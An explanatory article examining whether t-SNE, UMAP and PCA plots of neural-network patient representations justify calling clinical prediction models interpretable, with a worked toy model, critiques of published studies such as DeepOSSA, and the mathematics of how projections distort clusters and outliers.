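# Whether plots of learned patient representations show that a clinical prediction model is interpretable

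## Patient representations, plots of them, and what "interpretable" can mean

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will have some outcome, such as death or readmission. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the field's reporting guideline, says that thousands of new models appear each year. Most used to be regression equations, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results to get a risk. Many are now neural networks, which chain together so many sums of this kind that nobody can follow them on paper. Collins and colleagues add that with machine learning, it is sometimes unclear even which inputs a prediction uses.

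People who have to approve or use such a network want to know what it has learned, and medical researchers often answer with a plot. The network computes a list of numbers for each patient as an intermediate step towards its prediction. Researchers reduce those lists to two dimensions, draw one dot per patient and colour each dot by the patient's outcome. If the colours form separate clusters, they may present the plot as evidence that the model is interpretable. To judge that claim, readers need to know where the numbers come from and what "interpretable" is supposed to mean.

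### From a record to a risk

A hospital record mixes diagnosis codes, laboratory values, typed notes and images, but a neural network can only take numbers as input. Si, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Representation Learning of Patient Data from Electronic Health Records (EHR)*, reviewed 49 studies and found that 37 used codes alone. Most of those turned the codes into long lists of zeros with a 1 in the position for each code present. Laboratory values are already numbers, though developers usually rescale them. Notes are converted into word counts or word vectors, and an image is a grid of pixel brightnesses.

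The numbers then pass through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for one patient is the patient representation, or embedding. Treating the list as coordinates makes each patient a point in the hidden space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. A last step turns the representation into a predicted risk.

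An invented model, far too small for real use, makes this concrete. It estimates the risk of death for patients in intensive care from four inputs: blood lactate and age (both in standard deviations from the average patient), a 1 or 0 for a sepsis code, and a 1 or 0 for a mention of a ventilator in the notes. Its one hidden layer has three numbers:

h1 = max(0, lactate + 0.5 × sepsis)

h2 = max(0, age + ventilator)

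h3 = max(0, ventilator − lactate)

The output step computes z = −3 + 1.2 × h1 + 0.9 × h2 + 0.5 × h3 and converts it into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Three patients come out like this:

| Patient | Lactate | Sepsis code | Age | Ventilator | Representation | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (2.5, 1, 0) | 71% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | (1, 3, 0) | 71% |
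| C | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1.5) | 10% |

In a real model, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the known outcomes of the training patients. The developers keep a separate group, the test patients, out of training to measure how well the finished model predicts outcomes.

The training target also shapes the representations. In 30 of the 49 studies that Si and colleagues reviewed, the target was a label such as a diagnosis or another clinical outcome. In the rest, the network learned without such labels, for instance by reconstructing the records or filling in hidden codes. *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to predict readmission within 30 days. The network will arrange patients by whatever bears on readmission, and two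 kinds of anaemia may become harder to tell apart if the difference between them has little bearing on it.

Developers usually report performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that, for a randomly chosen pair of test patients, one who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a model with no ability to tell the two groups apart scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose the invented model has five test patients. The two who died had predicted risks of 71% and 10%, and the three survivors had 40%, 20% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor, and the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died in four of them, so its AUROC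 is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The AUROC depends on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although doctors who acted on the new numbers would withhold treatment from people in great danger. The calculation also uses only the final risks and the outcomes, so two models with entirely different hidden layers can have the same AUROC. This is one reason to examine the hidden layer as well.

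### How an embedding plot is made

Whoever draws the plot makes four choices, and the finished figure may reveal only some of them.

The first step in plotting patient representations is choosing which layer of the network to take them from. *DeepSeeNet* (2018), which describes a model that grades macular degeneration from photographs of the retina, uses the 128 numbers of the last hidden layer, one step before the output. An earlier layer of the same network would give a different plot of the same patients.

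Si and colleagues describe test patients as the usual choice for these plots. Test patients are a better choice than training patients because the network may have already fit the training patients' outcomes.

The next step is projection, which calculates each patient's position on the page. A flat plot has only two axes, so it cannot directly show a representation of 128 numbers, or even the three numbers of the invented model. The usual projection methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. They differ in what they preserve, and none can preserve everything.

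In the standard procedure, the projection positions the dots without using patient outcomes, though the network may well have used them during training. The dots are coloured afterwards, with red for patients who died and blue for those who survived. The same dots could just as easily be coloured by age or admitting hospital.

*PULSE-ICU* (2025), a model for intensive-care units, includes plots of this kind, in which each dot is one stay in the unit, red if the outcome occurred and blue if it did not. Each plot appears next to one from an untrained network with random weights, so readers can compare how the dots are arranged before and after training.

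A plot of the invented model's representations might show a thousand test patients, with those who died in a red patch on the right, survivors in a blue patch on the left, and a mixed strip between them. The caption might read, "The learned representations are clinically meaningful and interpretable."

### Two families of meaning

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and grouped the meanings in use into two families. One is transparency, or how the model works. The other is post-hoc explanation, which is information that people extract from a finished model. This information may be useful even if it doesn't explain how the model works.

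Transparency comes at three levels. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The invented model has it, since the calculations in the table above take a few minutes with a calculator. Models that are too large don't, and Lipton adds that this includes regression equations and decision trees with enough terms or branches.

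*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The invented model does less well here, because although h1 is roughly "signs of severe infection", it is hard to say what ventilator minus lactate measures. Lipton warns against taking even readable weights at face value. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

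*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Even a network as small as the invented one would lack it if an algorithm had to find its weights. So a model can be transparent at one level and opaque at another, and a reviewer learns little from the word "transparent" alone.

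Lipton's category of post-hoc explanation includes written justifications, visualisations, local explanations (which describe what one prediction depends on) and explanation by example (which lists the patients whose representations lie nearest to that of the patient in question). Lipton describes t-SNE plots of representations as a popular way of making visualisations "in the hope of determining qualitatively what a model has learned", and considers it an advantage of deep networks that they learn representations rich enough to plot. An author who calls an embedding plot a form of interpretability can therefore cite Lipton in support.

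In the same text, Lipton writes that anyone who claims post-hoc interpretability ought to set a clear objective and show that the explanation achieves it, because post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading. The meaning of "post-hoc" also varies. Lipton uses it for whatever else one can learn from the model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, adopt Lipton's division but describe post-hoc interpretation as an account of how the model behaved *and why*, which is a much harder standard for a scatter plot to meet.

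*A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) identifies five elements of interpretability, based on what radiologists and researchers need, and places t-SNE and UMAP under model transparency. It defines transparency as some degree of understanding of how the model produces its outputs. The plots belong there, it argues, because they are meant to overcome the model's black-box nature and can roughly show how the model organises its cases. Three of the other elements concern the image: where the decisive features are, what they look like, and what physical thing they correspond to. The remaining element is whether the information leads to some action.

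This contradicts Lipton, who classes the same plot as post-hoc. Lipton uses a strict notion of mechanism, and the plot of the invented model doesn't show the mechanism in that sense because it contains none of the weights and nobody could compute a risk from it. Wang and colleagues cite Lipton's levels of transparency but require only "some degree" of understanding, which a rough map of the hidden space may provide.

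In their review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) put the plots in their own category, "latent space interpretation", one of nine types of method. They define interpretability as any attempt to answer why the model makes a given prediction. Si and colleagues define it as the degree to which a human can understand the model's result *or* its learned patient representations. Under that second definition, a helpful picture of the representations counts as interpretability almost automatically, even if it explains no prediction. The same figure can therefore be called interpretable in two papers with quite different meanings.

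### Four claims one plot can support

It is easier to leave the word alone and ask what somebody wants the plot to prove. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a guide to such figures, recommends that authors state which conclusions a reader can draw from them. For a clinical prediction model there are four candidates, and the later sections test them in turn:

1. The claim of separation: patients with different outcomes lie apart in the hidden space.
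2. The claim of similarity: the plot shows which patients the model treats as alike.
3. The claim of use: the model bases its predictions on the clinical information that the plot displays.
4. The claim of reasons: one can tell why a particular patient received a particular prediction.

Different claims about interpretability need different evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the three-rung ladder from the theory of causation. Claims on the lowest rung are that two things occur together, claims on the middle rung are that changing the first changes the second, and claims on the top rung are that a change would have altered the result in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up. Joshi and colleagues wrote about language models, but the ladder applies to any network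 whose internal values can be recorded and altered.

The weakest claim is that the representations separate patients by outcome. Supporting it requires measuring the distance between outcome groups in the full representations of test patients, because the projection used for the plot may create gaps that are absent from the hidden space or remove gaps that are present there.

Similarity can also be observed, but two conditions must hold. Patients who are close together on the plot must be close in the hidden space, and patients who are close in the hidden space must be alike in some way a clinician would recognise. Salahuddin and colleagues warn that the second condition can fail. Good predictions do not guarantee it. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues illustrate this with two representations that have the same AUROC, 0.95, although one keeps clinically distinct groups of patients apart and the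 other merges them. "Alike" can also mean different things. In the invented model, patients A and B have the same predicted risk, 71%, but their hidden representations are far apart.

The claim that a model uses the information in its representation belongs on the middle rung. Changing the last weight in the invented model, the 0.5 in front of h3, to zero lowers Patient C's predicted risk from 10% to 5%. The dots on the plot don't move, because their positions depend on h1, h2 and h3, not on the weights applied afterwards. Patients would still spread out along h3 even though it no longer affected the predicted risk. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, in which someone alters the information in the representation, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the risk changes.

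Explaining why a model made a prediction requires the top rung, counterfactuals, applied to one patient at a time. If patient A's lactate had been average and everything else the same, the invented model would have given a risk of 27% instead of 71%. Without the sepsis code, it would have given 57%. The high lactate therefore raised this prediction more than the code did. This was easy to check because the model has four named inputs and anyone can rerun it. For language models, Joshi and colleagues consider claims of this type largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. These results also describe only the model. A real patient with normal lactate would probably have differed from patient A in other ways too, and the 27% does not estimate what lowering the lactate would have done for patient A.

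## Identifying the claim a paper makes from its plot

Few papers state explicitly that they are making a claim of separation or a claim of use, so readers have to infer which of the four claims a paper is making. They can do this from the sentence that gives the reason for making the plot, the heading above it, the variable used to colour the points, and the conclusions drawn from the plot in the discussion and abstract. These often disagree. For example, the results section may present a plot as a look at the hidden space, while the discussion uses it to support calling the model interpretable. The paper then needs evidence for the strongest claim it makes.

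The colours matter most. Colouring by outcome shows where the patients who died lie. Colouring by the model's predicted risk shows how the output varies across the hidden space, and colouring by an input, such as tumour stage, shows whether the representation retains information about that input. For test patients, only the outcome is neither an input to the network nor its output.

### Where the practice came from and how common it is

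Medical researchers already counted these plots as a form of interpretability in 2017. *Deep EHR* (Shickel, Tighe and colleagues, 2017) surveyed deep learning on health records up to August of that year and identified four techniques used to make models more interpretable. *Maximum activation* finds the inputs that most activate each hidden unit. *Constraints* force the weights into a more readable form, for instance by forbidding negative ones. *Mimic learning* trains a simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions. *Qualitative clustering* projects the representations, usually with t-SNE, and looks for groups. Shickel and colleagues called this last technique "a more indirect notion of interpretability". The description fits because, unlike the other techniques, plotting the representations does not lead back to named inputs or weights.

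Beaulieu-Jones and Greene trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. Their t-SNE plots show cases and controls before and during training. The raw records have little visible structure, but clear boundaries between the two groups appear during training. Since the autoencoder learned without the labels, the plots are decent evidence that training brought out a real difference between the groups.

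But all 20,000 patients and their diagnosis were simulated. Beaulieu-Jones and Greene built the simulation themselves, so they knew there was something to find. With hospital records, nobody knows this in advance, and two groups of real patients may appear apart on a plot because two clinics code their visits differently. Beaulieu-Jones and Greene also left a detailed analysis of what made up the groups for later work, although this is the part a clinician would want. Elsewhere, the survey lists the same plot among ways to *evaluate* such models, and there Shickel and colleagues describe spotting clusters as subjective. The survey thus uses one figure as evidence both that the method works and that people can understand it.

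For a count of how often researchers do this, the best source is Zheng, Bensahla and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making*. The review, from Geneva, covers 46 studies published between January 2019 and April 2024. Its tally of interpretation methods looks like this (one study can appear in several rows):

| Method of interpretation | Studies out of 46 |
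|---|---|
| t-SNE plot | 12 |
| Interpretation by medical experts | 10 |
| Attention weights | 6 |
| UMAP plot | 3 |
| Statistics on the clusters | 3 |
| Post-hoc methods applied to the trained model | 2 |

Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much one part of the input influences the processing of another. Zheng and colleagues use "post-hoc methods" to mean techniques that trace an output back to the inputs. Lipton uses the term more broadly, in a sense that would also include the plots.

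They write that most of the papers interpreted their results through t-SNE or UMAP plots, but by their own counts at most 15 of 46 did, about a third. Plots were still the most common method, and many studies seem to have attempted little interpretation at all. Only four studies reported a silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters separate. Zheng and colleagues warn that attention weights, t-SNE plots and manual inspection can all be subjective.

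The review covers only models that learn from coded records without outcome labels. These models make no predictions of their own to score, so plotting is a natural first step. Researchers who train networks on scans, or directly on outcomes, may use plots more or less often.

### From a look at the hidden space to an explanation of the model

The most modest use of a plot is to see what the representations encode after training. In *Transcriptome Transformer*, Koo, Sung and colleagues (2025) built a model that takes the activity of 1,000 genes in a breast tumour and predicts the patient's age, tumour size, grade, molecular subtype and survival together. They examined the learned representations in a t-SNE plot of the test patients, coloured once for each of the five targets. Younger and older patients occupy different regions, the basal subtype is separate from the others, and tumour size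 forms only a weak gradient.

This matches the accuracy figures. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.68 for age and 0.52 for tumour size, so the model predicts tumour size less well, and tumour size also organises the plot less clearly. Training had pushed the network to encode all five targets, and the plot confirms that it did. Koo and colleagues add that the shared space helps the model predict, which is closer to a claim of use. For biological interpretability, however, they use attention weights and an intervention, and an intervention of this kind can support a claim of use. When they raised the activity of a gene called *CCL19* in the input, the predicted risk fell, in line with earlier findings that patients with high *CCL19* do better.

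Other researchers offer the plot as a partial answer to the objection that their model is not interpretable. *Prediction of OncotypeDX recurrence score using hematoxylin and eosin-stained whole slide images* (Cohen, Shamai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts the score of a commercial 21-gene test from a slide of a breast tumour. Patients who score 26 or more are likely to benefit from chemotherapy. Cohen and colleagues list interpretability among their limitations and analyse the representations to "partially address" it. They split the patients at a *predicted* score of 26, then found two clusters in each group using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by distance. The average true scores of the four clusters were 16.50, 20.58, 29.77 and 36.26 at an Israeli hospital, and 16.27, 23.46, 33.20 and 33.45 in Chicago.

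Cohen and colleagues take this ordering as a sign that the hidden space is structured in line with genomic risk, and stress that the clustering did not use the true scores. But much of the ordering was to be expected. The network was trained on true scores, and its predictions correlate with them (0.605 and 0.519 at the two hospitals), so the upper half was almost certain to have the higher averages. Within a half, any two clusters can be listed in ascending order. The informative part is the size of the gap within each half, which is a quarter of a point in the upper half in Chicago. To their credit, they claim little, and concede that the learned features are still hard to match to anything a pathologist would recognise on the slide.

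A claim of similarity asks for more. Ruan, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Representation learning for clinical time series prediction tasks in electronic health records*, trained a recurrent autoencoder (one that reads a patient's hospital stays in order) on 4,682 people with heart failure in Shanghai. The point of the plot was to find patients in a similar condition, because doctors draw on experience with similar patients when they choose a treatment. Ruan and colleagues projected the representations with t-SNE, laid a grid of 30 by 30 blocks over the map and calculated a mortality rate for each block:

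mortality rate = records of patients who died / (all records in the block + 5)

Because 5 is added to the number of records in each block, a block whose only record is of a patient who died shows a rate of 1/6, or 17%, instead of 100%. The deaths fell into a few blocks, some with rates above 60%. Ruan and colleagues concluded that the representations are useful for calculating and visualising similarity between patients.

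The concentration of deaths is more interesting than it would be in a mortality model because the autoencoder never trained on deaths. Two features of the data weaken this evidence. First, the map has 10,898 dots for 4,682 patients because each patient has one dot per stay, computed from that stay and all earlier ones. A patient's dots therefore share much of their input and probably land close together. By the formula above, a rate over 60% takes at least eight records, which could come from only three or four people at the average of 2.3 dots per patient. Second, the hospital recorded only deaths on its own wards, so some patients counted as survivors may have died at home.

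The argument also has a gap, because Ruan and colleagues explicitly assume that patients who died are similar. Under this assumption, claiming that the representation groups similar patients means claiming that it separates those who died from those who survived. But a person who dies of kidney failure and one who dies of a sudden arrhythmia share an outcome, and a doctor looking for precedents would not treat them as alike.

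Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Deep-Learning-Based Natural Language Processing of Serial Free-Text Radiological Reports*, go on to make a claim about what their model relies on. The model predicts survival from the MRI reports of people with rectal cancer. They plotted its last hidden layer "to investigate what determines the survival prediction", colouring the dots by survival and then by whether the report contained certain phrases, such as "T3" (a tumour stage) or "mesorectal fat infiltration". The phrases were more common where survival was worse, with p-values below 0.05.

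Kim and colleagues sorted patients into risk groups by the model's own predictions. To choose phrases for the plot, they first looked for those that were more common in the reports of a high-risk group than in those of a low-risk group. These phrases will tend to gather in the high-risk part of the plot whether or not the model uses them, because it could be responding to other words that usually appear in the same reports. The p-values do not show whether the model uses a phrase, because they compare the survival of patients with and without it, and that comparison does not depend on the model. Deleting the phrase from a report and running the model again would have tested whether the model uses it.

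The model also predicted survival only a little better than guessing, so there was not much predictive ability to explain. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk died sooner, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's C-index on the test set was 0.595, or 0.579 with only each patient's first report, which is what the plot uses.

Gomaa, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multimodal deep learning survival prediction enabled by a transformer architecture*, make the claim mostly by placing a t-SNE plot under the heading "Deep Learning Model Explainability". Their model predicts survival in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from MRI scans and clinical and molecular data. In the plot, patients separate by whether the surgeon removed more than 90% of the tumour and by methylation of the *MGMT* gene, both of which go with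 longer survival. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that the model can differentiate and link key prognostic factors.

Both factors are inputs to the model, so, like h3 in the invented model, they could shape the plot without affecting the predicted risk. The paper has better evidence in its internal test results, where the C-index was 0.645 with scans alone and 0.707 with the clinical and molecular data added. The fuller model therefore seems to use those data as a group, but the plot doesn't show how much either factor affects the predicted risk.

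### DeepOSSA

*DeepOSSA* (Zhu, Sha and colleagues, October 2026) makes nearly the whole range of claims from one figure. The paper predicts survival in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and adolescents. It uses 895 patients from an American cancer registry, 627 for training and 268 for testing. Of the test patients, 94 died. The inputs are registry entries such as age, tumour size, stage, metastases and treatment.

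The network turns each entry into a short list of numbers and sends these lists down two paths. One is a transformer, a type of network in which each variable can affect how every other is processed. The other, which Zhu and colleagues call the debiasing tower, applies a single linear transformation. The model then combines the two results into one "fused" representation, which a small final network converts into a chance of dying in each time interval. The model's AUROC, averaged over five random splits of the data, was 0.806, compared with 0.780 for an ordinary Cox regression, the standard statistical model for survival.

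The figure is a t-SNE plot of the test patients' fused representations, printed twice. In the first copy, red dots are patients who died and green dots are the rest. Zhu and colleagues report that the groups form distinguishable clusters whose centres are 14.83 apart, which they call a substantial distance. A t-SNE map has no fixed scale, so this number means little by itself, and they don't report the spread of each group for comparison. The green group is also mixed, because it includes everyone who was not seen to die during follow-up, and some of those patients may have been followed only briefly.

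They infer from the distance between the clusters that the transformer has learned features related to survival. Even if the separation is real, the figure does not establish this, because the fused representation also contains the output of the linear path, and the clusters could come from either path. A plot of the transformer's output alone, or a separate plot for each path, would have been more relevant to the claim.

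In the second copy, the colours show the model's own predicted risk, which rises smoothly from one side of the map to the other. Zhu and colleagues take the agreement between the two copies as validation of the whole learning pipeline. But the model calculates the risk from the same numbers that are plotted, with only a small network in between, so one would expect a gradient whether the model is good or bad. The agreement between predicted risk and actual deaths is more informative, but the AUROC already measures it.

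Zhu and colleagues then make a much larger claim, that these results demonstrate the model's ability to capture interactions that a linear Cox model cannot represent, such as the danger of distant metastasis depending on whether the patient had surgery and chemotherapy. This is a specific claim of use, but neither copy of the plot shows metastasis, surgery or chemotherapy. Any support comes from the comparison of AUROCs, which differ by 0.026, and that difference does not identify any particular interaction. They add that patients with similar Cox risk scores but different clinical features occupy different regions of the hidden space. This claim of similarity could well be true, and they could easily have checked it by colouring the dots by Cox score and by clinical feature.

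By the discussion, the paper is using the plot to support calling the model interpretable: "This interpretability is further reinforced by the t-SNE visualization". The abstract calls the model "robust and interpretable".

Zhu and colleagues base their main case for interpretability on a separate analysis with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input variables, so "further reinforced" accurately describes the role they give the plot. SHAP ranks age first, then lung metastasis, then surgery, with surgery lowering the predicted risk, and they compare these results with earlier research on the disease. But the plot cannot reinforce the SHAP result, because it doesn't show which inputs matter. If the model had relied on entirely different variables and predicted equally well, the plot could look much the same.

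One test patient, a 13-year-old boy with metastases in bone, lung and liver, had neither surgery nor chemotherapy. The model gave him a risk of 0.970, and he died at 10 months. Another, a 17-year-old girl who also had metastatic disease, had both treatments. Her predicted risk was 0.460, and she was alive at 107 months. The risk colouring on the map shows that the boy's predicted risk is higher, but a reader cannot tell from the map whether the difference comes from the surgery, the chemotherapy, the number of metastases or the four years between their ages.

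### A more modest use of the same plot

Chen (2024) is more cautious about what such a figure can do. In *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, Chen points out that t-SNE is not designed to explain black-box models, meaning models whose inner workings people cannot follow, but that using it to plot an intermediate layer can help show what the hidden space has captured. Koo and colleagues use their plot in roughly this way.

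*A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models* (2023) includes PCA and t-SNE plots for DeepSurv, a neural version of Cox regression, on three datasets. The plots for handwritten digits with artificial survival times have clear clusters that correspond to groups of digits. The plots for the two clinical datasets, one of seriously ill hospital patients and one of people with breast cancer, have no clear clusters. This need not count against a model, because risk is a matter of degree and a network can rank patients well along a continuous cloud of points.

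The same work adds two cautions that apply to most of the papers above. First, t-SNE does not assign patients to clusters, so any groups on the map are the viewer's interpretation unless a separate algorithm produced them. Second, projecting the hidden space does not connect it to the original inputs, even with PCA, which is easier to interpret than t-SNE. Making that connection takes a further step. Kim and colleagues and Gomaa and colleagues began to make it by colouring their dots by inputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues relied on SHAP for this.

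The table below sorts the seven cases by what the researchers infer from the plot and its clusters, leaving aside their other analyses. The cases are illustrations, not a representative sample. The last column is empty because, when these researchers explain a particular patient's prediction, they use something other than the plot.

| Case | What the colours show | Separation | Similarity | Use | Reasons |
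|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu-Jones and Greene, as told by Shickel and colleagues | Case or control (simulated) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Cluster, with its average true score | Yes | No | No | No |
| Koo and colleagues | Age, tumour size, grade, subtype, survival | Yes | In part | In passing | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | Death in hospital | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Survival; phrases in the report | Yes | No | Yes | No |
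| Gomaa and colleagues | Two inputs: extent of surgery and *MGMT* status | Indirectly | No | Implied by the heading | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death; the model's own predicted risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

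## Checking what the projection keeps and what it distorts

Most of the papers above infer from a two-dimensional plot that groups of patients lie apart in the hidden space. How well the plot supports that inference depends on the projection. A gap between two clusters can be solid evidence on a PCA plot but weak evidence on a t-SNE or UMAP plot.

### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the three. The software subtracts the average representation from every patient's representation to centre them on zero. It then finds the direction along which the representations vary most, and the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. A patient's coordinates on the plot are the positions of the patient's representation along these two directions. The directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the representations, and each one's eigenvalue is the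 variance along it.

Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the variance that its direction captures. For patients A, B and C of the invented model, the shares are 69% and 31%. They add up to 100% because three points always lie in a plane, so a PCA plot of these patients would show every distance exactly. With real data, two axes usually miss much of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* includes PCA plots whose two axes capture 49% of the variance for one set of mouse brain cells, but under 7% for paragraphs from Wikipedia and 5.8% for human genomes.

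A PCA plot can show two patients closer together than they are in the model's hidden space, but never further apart. If the patients who died and the survivors form separate groups on the plot, they are at least that far apart in the hidden space. Overlap is much weaker evidence that the groups are mixed there, because they may separate along a third direction that the plot leaves out. Among the genomes, some people overlapped with others on the first two axes but were separate from them on the third. Even when the plot shows a gap, it may be small compared with how much the patients vary along all the omitted directions.

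### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) sacrifices most distances in order to keep neighbours together. The calculation has five steps.

1. The software turns distances in the hidden space into neighbour probabilities. For patient i, the probability of patient j is

   p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

   where d_ij is the distance between the two patients and the sum runs over every patient except i. The squared distance from patient A to patient B is 6.25, and from A to C it is 9.5. With σ = 1, A's neighbour probabilities are 84% for B and 16% for C.

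2. It chooses the width σ_i separately for each patient, to match a setting called *perplexity*. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p, and works as an effective number of neighbours. If 30 patients share the probability equally, the perplexity is 30. For patient A it is about 1.6, since B counts for much more than C.

3. It averages the two directions: p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of patients.

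4. It computes a similarity for each pair of dots on the page, using their distance r_ij there:

   q_ij = (1 + r_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r_kl²)⁻¹

   with the sum over all pairs. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly. At a distance of 3 the top of the fraction is 0.1, whereas the bell-shaped curve exp(−r²) would give 0.0001. Moderately similar patients can therefore sit well apart on the page, which stops the dots from crowding together.

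5. It moves the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

Each term in that last sum is multiplied by p_ij, so placing two close neighbours far apart increases the sum a lot, while getting the distance wrong between two patients who were never neighbours barely changes it. Step 2 also sets a separate width σ for each patient, small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so a tight group and a loose group can come out about the same size.

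UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each patient to a chosen number of nearest neighbours. It then arranges the dots, one per patient, as if linked dots attracted each other and all dots repelled each other. t-SNE can be described the same way, and according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* the main difference is that UMAP's attraction is stronger. This makes UMAP's clusters more compact, so some of the white space on a UMAP plot comes from the method rather than the patients.

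A t-SNE map depends on the perplexity and the starting positions of the dots as well as the data. At low perplexity only a few neighbours count, and one group of patients can break into fragments. Higher values bring out larger groupings. The starting positions matter because the mismatch that t-SNE minimises has many local minima, layouts that no small move of the dots can improve. Two runs from different starting positions can end with the same clusters in different places, or with one cluster split in two. Random starting positions depend on the seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the software's random choices. Reporting the seed lets other people reproduce the figure but doesn't make it more accurate. Starting from the PCA coordinates makes the broad layout less arbitrary. UMAP has the same weaknesses, with the number of neighbours in place of perplexity.

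### One plot, many data sets

The usual measure of how strongly patients cluster, independent of the plot, is the silhouette score. For each patient, *a* is the average distance to the other patients in the same group, and *b* is the average distance to patients in the nearest other group. The patient's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the silhouette score is the average over all patients. It is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart, about 0 when patients are no closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, and negative when they are closer to the other group.

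Imagine 100 test patients, of whom 50 died. The squared distance is 1 between any two patients with the same outcome and 9 between any two with different outcomes. Then a = 1 and b = 3, and the silhouette score is 0.67, which is high. Now add 100 to every squared distance:

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, same outcome | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance, different outcome | 9 | 109 |
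| Distances | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a same-outcome neighbour relative to the other kind (σ = 1) | 55 | 55 |
| t-SNE plot | Two clear clusters | The same two clear clusters |

The second data set barely has groups by the silhouette score, but t-SNE treats the two data sets identically because of the formula in step 1. Before the addition, a patient with the same outcome gets a weight of exp(−0.5) and a patient with a different outcome gets exp(−4.5). After it, the weights are exp(−50.5) and exp(−54.5). The extra factor of exp(−50) appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The neighbour probabilities therefore don't change, and the rest of the calculation uses only those probabilities.

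Data like this arise easily. Adding 100 to every squared distance is equivalent to adding one dimension per patient, in which that patient has the value 7.07 and everyone else has zero. Any two patients then differ by 7.07 in two of the added dimensions, and each difference adds about 50 to their squared distance. Random noise spread over many dimensions has nearly the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. As the number of dimensions in two clouds of random points increases from 250 to 500 and eventually to 4,000, the distances between points become more and more alike, but the t-SNE plot hardly changes.

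Theorists have proved that the problem in this example is general. For any data set with groups in it and a positive silhouette score, there are others with scores arbitrarily close to zero that give exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Some data sets with almost no clustering can even give a plot with a silhouette score of 1, the maximum. The proof may need nearly as many dimensions as there are patients, so a hidden layer of 128 numbers could not reproduce every such case for several hundred patients. Running PCA before t-SNE, a common practice, also breaks the exact match, but experiments with this step still produced similar plots for data with very different silhouette scores.

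Conversely, almost identical data can give completely different plots. Adding 10,000 instead of 100 to the squared distances in the example makes them 10,001 and 10,009, which differ by less than 0.1%. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances in another data set, with four groups instead of two, would also make them all close to 10,000. The two tables of distances would be practically the same, but one would give a plot with two clusters and the other a plot with four. This is mainly a danger when all the distances in the hidden space are nearly equal, which *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* describes as common in high-dimensional data. A developer can check for this by listing the distances.

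t-SNE can hide outliers. A patient's neighbour probabilities always sum to 1, however far the patient is from everybody else, and they pull the patient's dot towards the rest. On a finished t-SNE map with many dots, the gap between one dot and all the others provably can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, and in practice it is seldom more than a fifth of the width. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 were fraudulent and lay away from the others. PCA kept most of them separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate ones. On a plot of patients, somebody with a rare disease or a mistyped laboratory value could likewise disappear into a cluster. UMAP also hides outliers, and often puts them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tends to leave them at the edge.

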